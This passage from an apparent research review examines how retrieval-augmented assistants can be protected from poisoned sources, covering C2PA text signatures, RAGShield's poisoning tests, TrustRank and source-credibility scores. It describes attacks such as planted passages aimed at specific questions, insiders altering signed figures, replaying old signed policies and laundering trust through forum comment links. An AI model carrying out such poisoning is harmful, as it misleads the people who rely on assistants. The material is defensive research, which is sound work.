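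Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, object that this breaks Unicode's rules for the characters. They suggest that the EU's AI Act may explain the hurry, because it requires AI companies to mark generated text in machine-readable form. The method also creates a practical problem for retrieval systems, because a filter that removes invisible characters to stop hidden instructions, like those in the altered Claude skill described earlier, would delete the manifest too. Publishers can avoid this by storing the manifest separately, which C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* allows.

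Few publishers seem to sign text so far. In July, the news-industry standards body IPTC gave examples of public use in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). They included France Télévisions' daily news videos, several makes of camera and the output of AI companies, but no publisher that signs its articles. IPTC signs the images in its own blog posts. Outside C2PA, the US Government Publishing Office signs documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no such system. An assistant that accepted only signed text would ignore nearly all of the web.

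A signed article might not identify its publisher. Under C2PA's current rules, the main signature comes from the tool that made the file, such as a camera or an editing program. A publisher that wants to identify itself adds a second signature with its own certificate, which IPTC says costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. A retrieval system that checks only the main signature could identify the software that produced an article but not its publisher.

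For the second signature, a program can consult IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List*, which includes Agence France-Presse and Deutsche Welle. IPTC confirms that these organisations publish news but doesn't judge the news's quality or truth. It also says of the credentials, "They don't tell you whether the content is true".

### What critics found in 2026

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), C2PA makes two narrow security claims: that a checking program can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to the file, except in ranges the signer left out of the hash. The paper concludes that C2PA achieves neither, mainly because checking programs don't have to find out whether a certificate's owner has revoked (cancelled) it, for example after a theft.

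A photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate. Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid, while another approved checker reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. In another test, researchers changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had left the location out of the hash, so a checker displayed the false location without a warning.

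All these examples involve images, but revocation matters just as much for text, and a signer can also leave parts of a text file out of the hash. A retrieval system could guard against such omissions by giving the model only text that the hash covers.

IPTC, which promotes the standard, says that recent versions have fixed problems in early ones. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that version 2.3 includes some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their account is more convincing because they name the faults and show them in approved products.

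Better checking wouldn't help when the signer's own statements mislead. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with AI and added an invisible watermark marking them as synthetic. They then signed manifests that described the images as edited in a photo program and didn't mention AI. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose AI, so the manifests were valid even though the watermark in the same file contradicted them.

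Nemecek and colleagues made their own certificates, so a checker that accepted only recognised issuers would have rejected these files. A signer with a recognised certificate could still leave out the same fact. Comparing the manifest with the watermark sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, but ordinary articles rarely carry a watermark.

### RAGShield's test of signatures

The first version of *RAGShield*, from April 2026, used signatures to defend against corpus poisoning. Each document arrives with an attestation, a fixed set of fields that includes its hash and signature. The system checks these, rejects unsigned and forged documents, and places each remaining document in one of five trust tiers, which affect its ranking. It also compares each new document with the existing corpus, looking for contradictions, unusual numbers and claims that no other source supports.

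Patil tested the design on 500 passages from the Natural Questions dataset, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger with a false signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
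| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who also plants supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped everyone who lacked a key and made no difference to insiders, because the system was designed to reject documents without a valid signature and an insider can produce one. The test simulated digital signatures with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check an authentication code, so any program able to check a document could also forge a signature. The zeros for outsiders and forgers assume that signatures work as intended, so they don't measure how hard signatures are to defeat in practice.

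Signatures added nothing in this test because the content checks stopped every attack without them. They may still be useful in a larger corpus, where comparing documents is harder. The test used only 200 questions, so the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Without defences, attacks succeeded far less often than the 90% in PoisonedRAG, probably because the five kinds of attacker had only 63 documents between them, so most questions had no document aimed at them.

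Patil then looked for an attack that the full system would miss. An insider changed one number in each of 20 documents already in the corpus, such as 1788 to 1789, and succeeded for 17.5% of questions. The content checks examined only new documents and used existing ones as the standard. For the same reason, the defence weakened when the corpus contained false documents from the start. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when these documents made up 5% of the corpus, and 12.9% when they made up 10%.

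Patil proposes recording every document's hash when the system starts and requiring a new attestation for any change. This would reveal secret edits to documents in the database. It wouldn't stop an insider authorised to sign new versions, unless the company also required a second person's signature.

### A signed wrong number

Patil later rewrote *RAGShield* to focus on this weakness and changed its subtitle to "Detecting Numerical Claim Manipulation in Government RAG Systems". The new version proves that a defence which checks only signatures gives no protection against an insider with a valid key, because the insider can change a number and sign the result, and the check will succeed.

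Defences that compare embeddings don't help much either, because a passage's vector depends mostly on its subject. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the vector almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.9998). Across 174 such changes and two embedding models, no change moved the vector enough to trigger a filter at either of the two usual thresholds.

The rewritten system instead extracts each number along with what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single person, and compares it with other documents. It caught all 430 attacks built from real US tax publications, while the embedding-based defences missed 79–90%. But the correct figures came from the same collection of publications, so the system probably had the right number available each time.

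A company's leave policy would be harder to protect in this way. If the staff handbook gives twelve weeks of leave, a signed page that gives ten will stand out. But if the page is the only document on the subject, the system has nothing to compare it with. An honest change to the policy would also look suspicious until somebody updated the handbook. And the method covers only numbers, so it would miss a false sentence saying that managers may refuse leave.

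### Does signing 95% of a corpus protect the rest?

Few operators can get every document signed. The first version of *RAGShield* offers a reassuring bound for those that can't. If $p$ is the share of documents with signatures and $A_0$ is the attack success rate without a defence, the success rate with the defence is supposed to satisfy

$$A \le (1 - p)\,A_0$$

With 95% of documents signed and a baseline of 90%, this gives $0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.045$, or 4.5%.

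Suppose a system accepts unsigned text, and 95,000 of the 100,000 documents in its corpus are signed. An attacker adds five unsigned passages written for one question, as in PoisonedRAG. The signed share falls only from 95% to 94.995%, but the five passages can take the top five places in the search results. The attack's success rate for that question could therefore stay near 90%, 20 times the bound.

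If the operator rejected all unsigned documents, an outsider's success rate would fall to zero even if only half the original corpus had been signed. In both cases, the result depends on how the system treats unsigned documents and hardly at all on how many there are.

The arithmetic does work if the assistant uses unsigned text only when no signed document answers the question, and $p$ is the share of questions that signed documents can answer. With $p$ at 95%, the attacker would succeed an average of at most 4.5% of the time across all questions. But a sensible attacker would choose questions from the 5% without a signed answer, where the success rate could still be 90%.

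An attacker can also make a signed document look unsigned by deleting its signature. According to C2PA's *Security Considerations*, the standard does not protect against complete removal of a manifest. A system that rejects unsigned text would then discard a genuine document, and one that accepts unsigned text would be unable to confirm that the document was genuine.

### Conversion and chunks

A signature covers a document's exact bytes, but retrieval systems rarely keep the bytes they receive. They convert PDFs to plain text, strip menus from web pages and cut the result into chunks. Each step changes the hash, so the publisher's signature can't be used to verify a chunk.

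C2PA tolerates a few harmless changes in plain text. Unicode can encode "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library, converts both to the same form before hashing. For structured text, the standard hashes the file exactly as stored, so even converting Windows line endings to Linux ones would break the signature. Many publishing systems also strip metadata unless configured not to, so a document can lose its whole manifest before it leaves the publisher's site.

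The simplest solution is to check the signature on the original file when it arrives, then have the operator's system sign a record for each chunk, as RAGtrap does. The operator should keep the original so an investigator can check it again. Each chunk's record is reliable only if the operator's software extracted the text correctly, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover that step.

### Stolen keys and old versions

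Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything as its owner. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that makes signatures but never releases it. This doesn't help if the publishing system automatically signs everything an editor posts, because someone with the editor's password would get valid signatures without stealing the key. For important pages, such as the leave policy, a second person could approve each signature.

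After a signing key is stolen, the owner revokes its certificate, and the revocation has to reach every system that relies on it. An assistant that checks signatures only when documents arrive would keep using documents the thief signed, so it should also check the documents it already holds against new revocations. Rejecting everything the key ever signed would be safe but would discard years of genuine documents. If the theft happened on 1 March, the operator could keep the documents that arrived before that date according to its own log.

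The date in the signature may be less reliable than the log. C2PA can attach a timestamp from an outside service, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace it without detection. Certificates also expire. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although the file hadn't changed. An assistant that rechecks old documents needs to treat an expired certificate differently from a revoked one.

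Signatures also depend on the mathematics behind them. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

An attacker may be able to mislead the assistant with an old signed document, without stealing a key or breaking an algorithm. Suppose the company gave ten weeks of leave until 2024 and then raised it to twelve. The department signed both policies, and both signatures are still valid. Anyone who kept the old file could submit it again, and the assistant might tell employees that they get ten weeks. Security engineers call this a replay attack. The attacker could make the old policy more convincing by replacing its timestamp with a recent one.

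To prevent replay, the department can include a document name and version number in the text it signs. The assistant stores the highest version it has accepted under each name and rejects anything lower. To return to an earlier policy, the department signs the old text again with a higher number. It could also sign a list of all its current documents, so that the assistant can drop policies the department has withdrawn without replacing.

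Old figures can reappear without an attack, for instance when a connector copies an archive folder. The rewritten *RAGShield* checks for figures from the wrong tax year by comparing each change with the government's usual update schedule. It classified all eight test cases correctly, but eight is too few to show how often it would flag a legitimate change as an attack.

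## How did search engines use links to fight spam?

A signature can show who approved a page, but not whether that person or organisation is worth listening to, and most web pages have no signature. Search engines have had to rank unsigned pages by strangers since the 1990s. Links between pages have been one of their main clues, because a link usually means that somebody thought the other page was worth visiting.

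### PageRank and link farms

PageRank, which Google's founders and two colleagues described in 1998, gives every page a score based on the scores of the pages that link to it. In the notation of Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, the score of page $p$ is

$$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\frac{1}{N}$$

The sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, $\omega(q)$ is the number of links on $q$, and $N$ is the number of pages on the web. $\alpha$ is usually 0.85, so each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives the same small amount, no matter who made it.

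Spammers exploited the fixed amount with link farms, which are large groups of worthless pages that link to one target. Each extra page brings its own fixed amount and passes most of it on. If a target exchanges links with $k$ farm pages, and no other page links to any of them, the formula gives the target a score of

$$\frac{1 + \alpha k}{(1+\alpha)N}$$

With 1,000 farm pages, this is about 460 times the average score, and the spammer hasn't needed a link from anybody else.

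### Spreading trust from a few checked pages

TrustRank takes the fixed amount away from every page except a small set of "seeds" that a person has checked. The formula is otherwise the same:

$$t(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,d(p)$$

With $n$ good seeds, $d(p)$ is $1/n$ for each seed and 0 for every other page. The software starts with $t = d$ and applies the formula repeatedly, 20 times in the original experiment. The pages in a link farm start with no trust, so they have none to pass on, however many there are.

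The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call "approximate isolation". Spam pages often link to good pages, but this doesn't make them more trusted, because trust passes only from the linking page to the linked page. The assumption can fail when a spammer posts a link on an unmoderated message board. It can also fail when a spammer sets up a "honey pot", a site that offers something useful, such as copies of software manuals, along with hidden links to spam. When good pages link to the site, some of their trust reaches the spam.

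Trust also becomes less reliable with distance from the seeds, so the formula reduces it in two ways. Multiplying by $\alpha$ cuts it by 15% at each step, and dividing by $\omega(q)$ gives each link a smaller share of the page's trust when the page has many links. Gyöngyi and colleagues reason that somebody who puts hundreds of links on a page probably checks each one less carefully.

### A five-site example

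Some of the sites from the router search described earlier can serve as an example. The telecoms regulator is the only seed, and it links to the news site and the public forum. The news site links to the forum, and the forum links back to the regulator. The impostor who runs the fake support site has also made a helper site, and the two sites link only to each other.

| Step | Regulator | News | Forum | Impostor | Helper |
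|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 0.064 | 0.425 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.452 | 0.192 | 0.356 | 0 | 0 |

In step 2, for example, the forum receives 0.85 × 0.150 / 2 = 0.064 from the regulator and 0.85 × 0.425 = 0.361 from the news site, which add up to 0.425.

Suppose the impostor posts a comment on the forum with a link to the fake support site. The forum then divides its trust between the regulator and the impostor. The next table shows both kinds of score before and after the comment, once they have stopped changing.

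| Site | PageRank | TrustRank | PageRank after comment | TrustRank after comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (seed) | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| News | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Forum | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Impostor | 0.20 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Helper | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Before the comment, PageRank ranks the impostor above the news site, while TrustRank gives it a score of zero. Afterwards, the impostor has the highest TrustRank, above even the seed. This is partly because the forum has only two links, so half of the trust it passes on goes to the impostor. The impostor and its helper then pass that trust back and forth, which multiplies the impostor's share by 3.6. On the real web, each link on a page with 100 links would carry only a hundredth of the trust the page passes on, so one comment would do much less damage. But TrustRank still can't detect that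 the link was a mistake.

### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on all the pages that AltaVista, then a major search engine, had indexed by August 2003. They grouped these several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and scored each site instead of each page to save computing time.

A seed is most useful if trust can reach many other sites from it. To find such sites, the researchers reversed every link and ran PageRank, which then gave high scores to sites that lead to many others. Many of the highest-scoring sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory with its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and removed any that the major web directories didn't list, which left about 7,900. They then examined the first 1,250 by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable body,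 such as a government agency, university or company, so that it was less likely to deteriorate later.

To test TrustRank, the researchers divided the sites into 20 bands by PageRank, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The top band had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They examined 50 random sites from each band and could classify 748 of the 1,000 as good or spam. They also sorted the sites by TrustRank into 20 bands with the same numbers of sites as the PageRank bands.

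Nearly 20% of the sites in the second PageRank band were spam, and the share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank bands had almost no spam, but the share rose further down, reaching 31% in the eleventh. TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank band down by seven bands on average and left good sites mostly where they were.

TrustRank was much less useful as a cutoff for filtering out sites. A search engine that kept only the top ten bands would have lost 45% of the good sites in the sample. Of the sampled sites it kept, 86% would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless they were seeds.

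The percentages for individual bands come from a few dozen sites each, and one of the researchers did all the classifying. That researcher looked for attempts to deceive search engines, not for factual errors. The spammers of 2003 were trying to beat other ranking methods, so the experiment doesn't show how well TrustRank works against spammers who know about it.

### Uneven seeds and known spam

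The choice of seeds can favour some subjects over others. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, showed this by dividing the $m$ seeds by topic. If topic $i$ has $m_i$ seeds, and $t_i$ is the TrustRank score using only those seeds, then

$$t = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\, t_i$$

A topic with ten times as many seed sites gets ten times the weight. If a spammer fools one sports site, the spammer's pages could rank above honest pages about image processing just because the seed list has more sports sites.

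The simplest correction is to add up the $t_i$ without the weights. In one of their examples, a network of eight pages, TrustRank gave a score of 0.085 to a page two links away from the seeds and only 0.060 to a page one link away from the only seed on a smaller topic. The unweighted sum gave them scores of 0.152 and 0.173, which put the closer page ahead. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to topics whose seeds had high PageRank. In tests on a general web crawl and a Swiss one, their best version reduced spam among top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with TrustRank.

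The correction lets spammers gain more from links in small topics. Suppose one of 20 topics has 10 of the 1,000 seeds. It supplies 1% of all trust under ordinary TrustRank but 5% under the unweighted sum, so a spammer who gets a link from one of its seeds gains five times as much trust. Small topics may also have fewer people looking out for spam.

Anti-Trust Rank, which Vijay Krishnan and Rashmi Raj proposed in 2006, starts from known spam and works backwards. It assumes that a page linking to spam is probably spam too, so distrust flows from a page to the pages that link to it:

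$$a(p) = \alpha \sum_{p \to q} \frac{a(q)}{\iota(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,s(p)$$

Here $\iota(q)$ is the number of links pointing to $q$, and $s$ divides the starting distrust equally among the known spam pages. If the impostor is the only known spam in the five-site example, all the distrust stays with the impostor and its helper until the comment appears. The forum then scores 0.30, worse than the impostor's 0.23, and the regulator scores 0.24 because it links to the forum and the news site.

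Such a small network exaggerates the effect, but a spammer could still damage an honest forum by posting links there. Distrust scores therefore seem safer for choosing which pages a person should check than for removing pages automatically.

### How spammers got links from good sites

A spammer facing TrustRank needs links from trusted sites, and can buy them. An advertiser might pay a newspaper for an article with a link in it, or send a blogger a free product in return for a review. The formula treats a bought link the same as one that an editor chose freely. Google bans both practices unless the site marks the link as "nofollow" or "sponsored" in the page's code, so that the search engine passes on no credit. This rule relies on sellers to mark links honestly, even though doing so removes much of what the buyer paid for.

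Marking works better against comment links, because the site's owner usually gains nothing from them. If the forum's software had marked every link in a comment as "nofollow", the impostor's TrustRank would have stayed at zero, but links that honest members posted would have lost their credit too.

Spammers can also buy expired domains, which keep their old links. Google gives the example of casino pages on what used to be an elementary school's site. It banned the practice in March 2024, according to its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The identifiable organisations that controlled the AltaVista seeds were less likely to let their domains lapse, but Wu and colleagues warned that a spammer might already have taken over some of the sites in a public directory.

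### Renting a section of a trusted site

The same announcement introduced a policy on site reputation abuse, which means publishing outside material on a strong site to benefit from its ranking. The spammer doesn't need to obtain a link, because Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. A casino advertisement on a medical site can therefore start with the reputation that the site's doctors earned.

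Google's site reputation abuse policy doesn't cover forums or comment sections, which fall under separate spam rules. A reviewer can impose a "manual action", which lowers the offending pages in search results or removes them. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google warned publishers that moving the pages to another part of their site to avoid the policy might lead to wider penalties.

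Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links are a normal source of income, and that a manual action could remove a section from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). The European Commission opened an inquiry in November 2025 (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). It investigated whether Google gave publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, as the EU's Digital Markets Act requires (SCL, 2025, *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*). The act applies to large platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, so a company choosing sources for its own assistant has no such duty.

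Google offered changes in May 2026, and its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the result in August. Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those searches, Google may instead separate a section from the rest of its site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. The old penalties still apply elsewhere.

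The Commission welcomed what its spokesman called the "repeal" of the policy and said it would monitor the replacement (The Express Tribune, *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have formally closed the case. In early November, Google was telling owners of previously penalised sites that the old manual actions no longer applied in the area (Dobler, *Google-Mails*, 2026).

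Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares separation to "a withdrawal of a subsidy". Separation deals with the cause more directly than a penalty does, because the casino page loses only the advantage it gained from its host site. But this doesn't happen at once, and Google has given no timetable. In the meantime, the same page could rank well in Berlin and badly in Boston, so an AI agent that relies on Google's results might find it in one city and miss it in the other.

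Google decides whether a section belongs with its site by looking at how much control the publisher has over it. Reviewers consider whether the design and quality match the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for the text, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. They would probably accept a coupon page that a newspaper edits with a partner, but not an unsigned article about cannabis oils copied from an online shop. An operator drawing up an allowlist could ask the same questions about each section of a site.

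### Using links in retrieval

Links have a clear advantage over similarity as a basis for ranking documents, because an attacker can write a passage that closely matches a question but can't make a trusted site link to it. If a retrieval system spread trust through links from seed sites that people had checked, five planted passages on the attacker's own sites would all score zero, even if they linked to and agreed with one another. Getting thousands of links from reputable sites would be expensive, but getting one may take only as long as writing a comment, so the protection is weakest on sites where the public can post.

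Scoring whole sites creates a different problem, because every page on a site gets the same score. Gyöngyi and colleagues had to leave 22 sites out of their test because the sites hosted many people's personal pages and were neither good nor bad as a whole. They point out that scoring individual pages would have avoided this. But a new page has few or no links, so a page-level score would give a regulator's new safety warning the same score as new spam. This is probably one reason search engines still rely on a domain's past record.

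Documents inside a company may have no links pointing to them. People rarely link to an email or a support ticket, and a PDF of the leave policy may just sit in a shared folder. TrustRank would give unlinked documents like these a score of zero, as it did the 13 million unlinked sites in AltaVista's index. A company wiki has links, but many come from automatic menus, and anyone who can edit a well-linked page can add a link to their own page.

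## Where do trust scores for sources come from?

Link-based scores don't work for documents that nobody links to, and they tend to measure popularity more than accuracy. Trust scores can also come from people who read and rate a site, or from a program that combines facts about the domain, such as its age and past ratings. A program can instead compare many sources' answers to the same questions and score each source by how often it agrees with the rest.

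### Ratings by people

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists check news sites against nine pass-or-fail criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, gives the points for each:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors openly | 12.5 |
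| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks it for comment, and editors review the result. Sites with 60 points or more fall into one of three "credible" bands. A site that failed the first two criteria and passed the rest would get exactly 60. An accurate site that hid its owner, editor and writers and never published a correction would get 70.

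NewsGuard gives no score to platforms that mainly host users' posts with little vetting, so an operator has to choose its own score for them.

Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, scores factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), the opposite direction from NewsGuard. Failed fact checks count for 40%, sourcing and transparency for 25% each, and one-sidedness for 10%. In an example from Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, an outlet scores 4, 6, 7 and 6 on these, which gives

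$$0.40 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 7 + 0.10 \times 6 = 5.45$$

and a rating of "Mixed". Reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories, though they may read many more.

Human ratings take a lot of work, which limits how many sites they can cover. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* advertises coverage of more than 35,000 news sources, including television and podcasts, and Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 9,850 active sources.

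### Do the raters agree?

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters mostly agreed on which sites were better than others. But the sets weren't all independent, since one of them, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

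Raters can agree on the order of sites and still give them very different scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the progressive news site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a panel of eight professional fact-checkers. A cutoff of 0.60 would reject 29% of the domains that the rating company Ad Fontes Media scored, but 80% of those the panel scored. Part of that gap comes from the choice of sites, because two-thirds of the panel's 60 domains were hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. Even so, an operator can't apply a cutoff designed for one set of ratings to another.

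Lin and colleagues also merged the ratings into a single score for each source. They used a statistical model to fill in missing ratings, then found the one scale that accounted for most of the variation (68%). Reuters scores 1.00, the Guardian 0.75, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News 0.00. The public version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company doesn't allow others to publish merged scores that include them.

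### What score does an unrated site get?

Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Trust Reports*, used the merged scores in a system for the 2025 edition of TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. In the part called DRAGUN, participants' systems produced reports to help readers judge whether to trust a news article. For each question about the article, the system looked through the top 100 documents and kept the first three that a language model judged relevant and whose domain scored at least 0.7. Domains missing from the list scored 0.0 and were therefore excluded.

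A list of news sites leaves out many good sources. If the telecoms regulator from the router example weren't on the list, the filter would give it the same score as Natural News and a lower score than Fox News. Although the filter uses graded scores, its default score for unlisted sources makes it work like an allowlist.

When fewer than three documents passed, the system kept "all qualifying relevant documents". It isn't clear whether those documents still had to meet the trust threshold. If they didn't, a planted page on an unrated site could be kept whenever few rated outlets had covered the subject.

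The reports scored poorly, averaging about 0.08 on the organisers' measure of support, and nine of the 30 scored zero. Alwasiak and colleagues submitted only one version, with the filter on, so the result doesn't show whether the filter helped. They also found that reranking raised the average trust score of the retrieved documents. But because unrated domains counted as zero, the average would rise whenever a rated site replaced an unrated one, even if the unrated page was better.

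Other projects chose different defaults. The Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every unlisted domain a 1. One was whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers had rated 0.00. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later merged set of 24,000 domains, includes 892 university domains from a world ranking. Science Feedback counts a place in that ranking as a full mark for credibility.

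A neutral default score for unrated sites has the same weakness as a blocklist, because a site with a very low rating can improve its score by moving to a new address.

### Combining several signals

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, built scores for 2,672 domains, nearly all of them with known credibility problems. They recommend treating any domain not on the list as unknown. The formula is

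$$S = 0.50\,s_{\text{cat}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{iffy}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{fc}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{rank}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{age}} + w_{\text{fill}}\,s_{\text{cat}}$$

The category score $s_{\text{cat}}$ comes from existing lists and runs from 0 for fake news through 0.5 for mixed to 1 for reliable. $s_{\text{iffy}}$ is the site's score in the Iffy index, and $s_{\text{fc}}$ falls as fact-checkers review more of its claims. The other two measure popularity and age:

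$$s_{\text{rank}} = 1 - \frac{\log_{10}(\text{rank})}{6} \qquad s_{\text{age}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{years}}{20}\right)$$

When a signal is missing, $w_{\text{fill}}$ gives its weight to the category score.

Suppose an invented "mixed" site has an Iffy score of 0.4, ranks 10,000th in popularity and is 14 years old. Fact-checkers haven't reviewed any of its claims, so that signal is missing and its weight of 0.15 goes to the category. The popularity score is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33, and the age score is 14/20 = 0.70. The total is

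$$0.250 + 0.060 + 0.017 + 0.035 + 0.075 = 0.437$$

The printed weights add up to 0.90, but the highest score in the dataset is 0.962, so the program must also use the remaining 0.10. If it adds that 0.10 to the category's weight, the site's score is 0.49.

The formula can also give a site a lower score for having a popularity rank than for having none. If the site had no rank, the 0.05 weight for popularity would go to its category and add 0.025, more than the 0.017 it gets for ranking 10,000th. A mixed site gains from being ranked only if it is among the 1,000 most popular.

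### Which signals can an attacker buy?

An attacker can buy an old domain and pay for visitors to try to raise a site's trust score. In CRED-1, age and popularity together can add at most 0.10 to the score, and Loth and colleagues took the popularity ranks from a list designed to resist manipulation. Domain age also wouldn't be much use as a warning sign, because the median domain in CRED-1, which contains mostly bad sites, was 14 years old.

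The source's category matters far more. An attacker can get a good category by buying a lapsed domain that still has one, at least until somebody updates the lists.

Age and popularity count for more in Media Bias/Fact Check's overall credibility rating, which is separate from its factual score. Traffic and age supply up to three of the ten points. In one of its examples, the Bangkok Post gets one point for factual reporting, two for limited political bias, two for traffic and one for age, then loses one for restrictions on the press. Its total of five means "Medium" credibility, but without the points for traffic and age it would have two, which means "Low". An operator worried about attackers would do better to use the factual score.

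NewsGuard gives 25 points for transparency. To earn them, an attacker could invent an owner, an editor and a few writers in an afternoon. A journalist who investigates the owner may notice that none of these people exist, but a program that only looks for an "About us" page would not.

### Scoring sources by their facts

A program can also judge a site by whether its facts are right. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried this at Google in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, which defines a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. A site that states only a few facts therefore isn't penalised if they are right.

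Nobody could check all those facts by hand, so the program estimates which facts are true and how accurate each source is at the same time. It starts by assuming, for example, that every source is 80% accurate. It uses these accuracies to work out how likely each fact is to be true, then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its facts. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing much.

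The software that read the pages made many more mistakes than the pages did. In one example, five programs read eight pages to find Barack Obama's nationality. Four of the pages give it as USA, two give it as Kenya and two don't mention it, but the programs report "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the reliability of each reading program separately, so that a site didn't lose trust because a program had misread it.

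The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. The scores had almost no relationship to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by factual accuracy. They also checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5, so the method found good sites that a ranking based on links would have missed.

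Twelve of the 100 failed because their facts were mostly trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that each film is in Hindi. A spammer could therefore earn a high score by filling a site with obvious truths. The method also assumes that sources are independent, so if one site copies another, the program counts the same claim twice. Dong and colleagues left detecting copying across billions of sources as an open problem.

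### Estimating reliability for retrieval

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted the idea to language models. Their system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate and estimates the sources' reliability before users ask anything:

1. It writes fact-checking questions based on the documents. A page blaming 5G networks for COVID-19 might lead to the question "What causes COVID-19?"
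2. For each question, a language model answers once per source, using only that source's documents. If the documents don't support the answer, the system changes it to "I don't know".
3. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a weighted majority vote. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
4. Each source's reliability $w_i$ is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring "I don't know".
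5. The system turns reliability into a new weight, $v_i = N w_i - 1$, where $N$ is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

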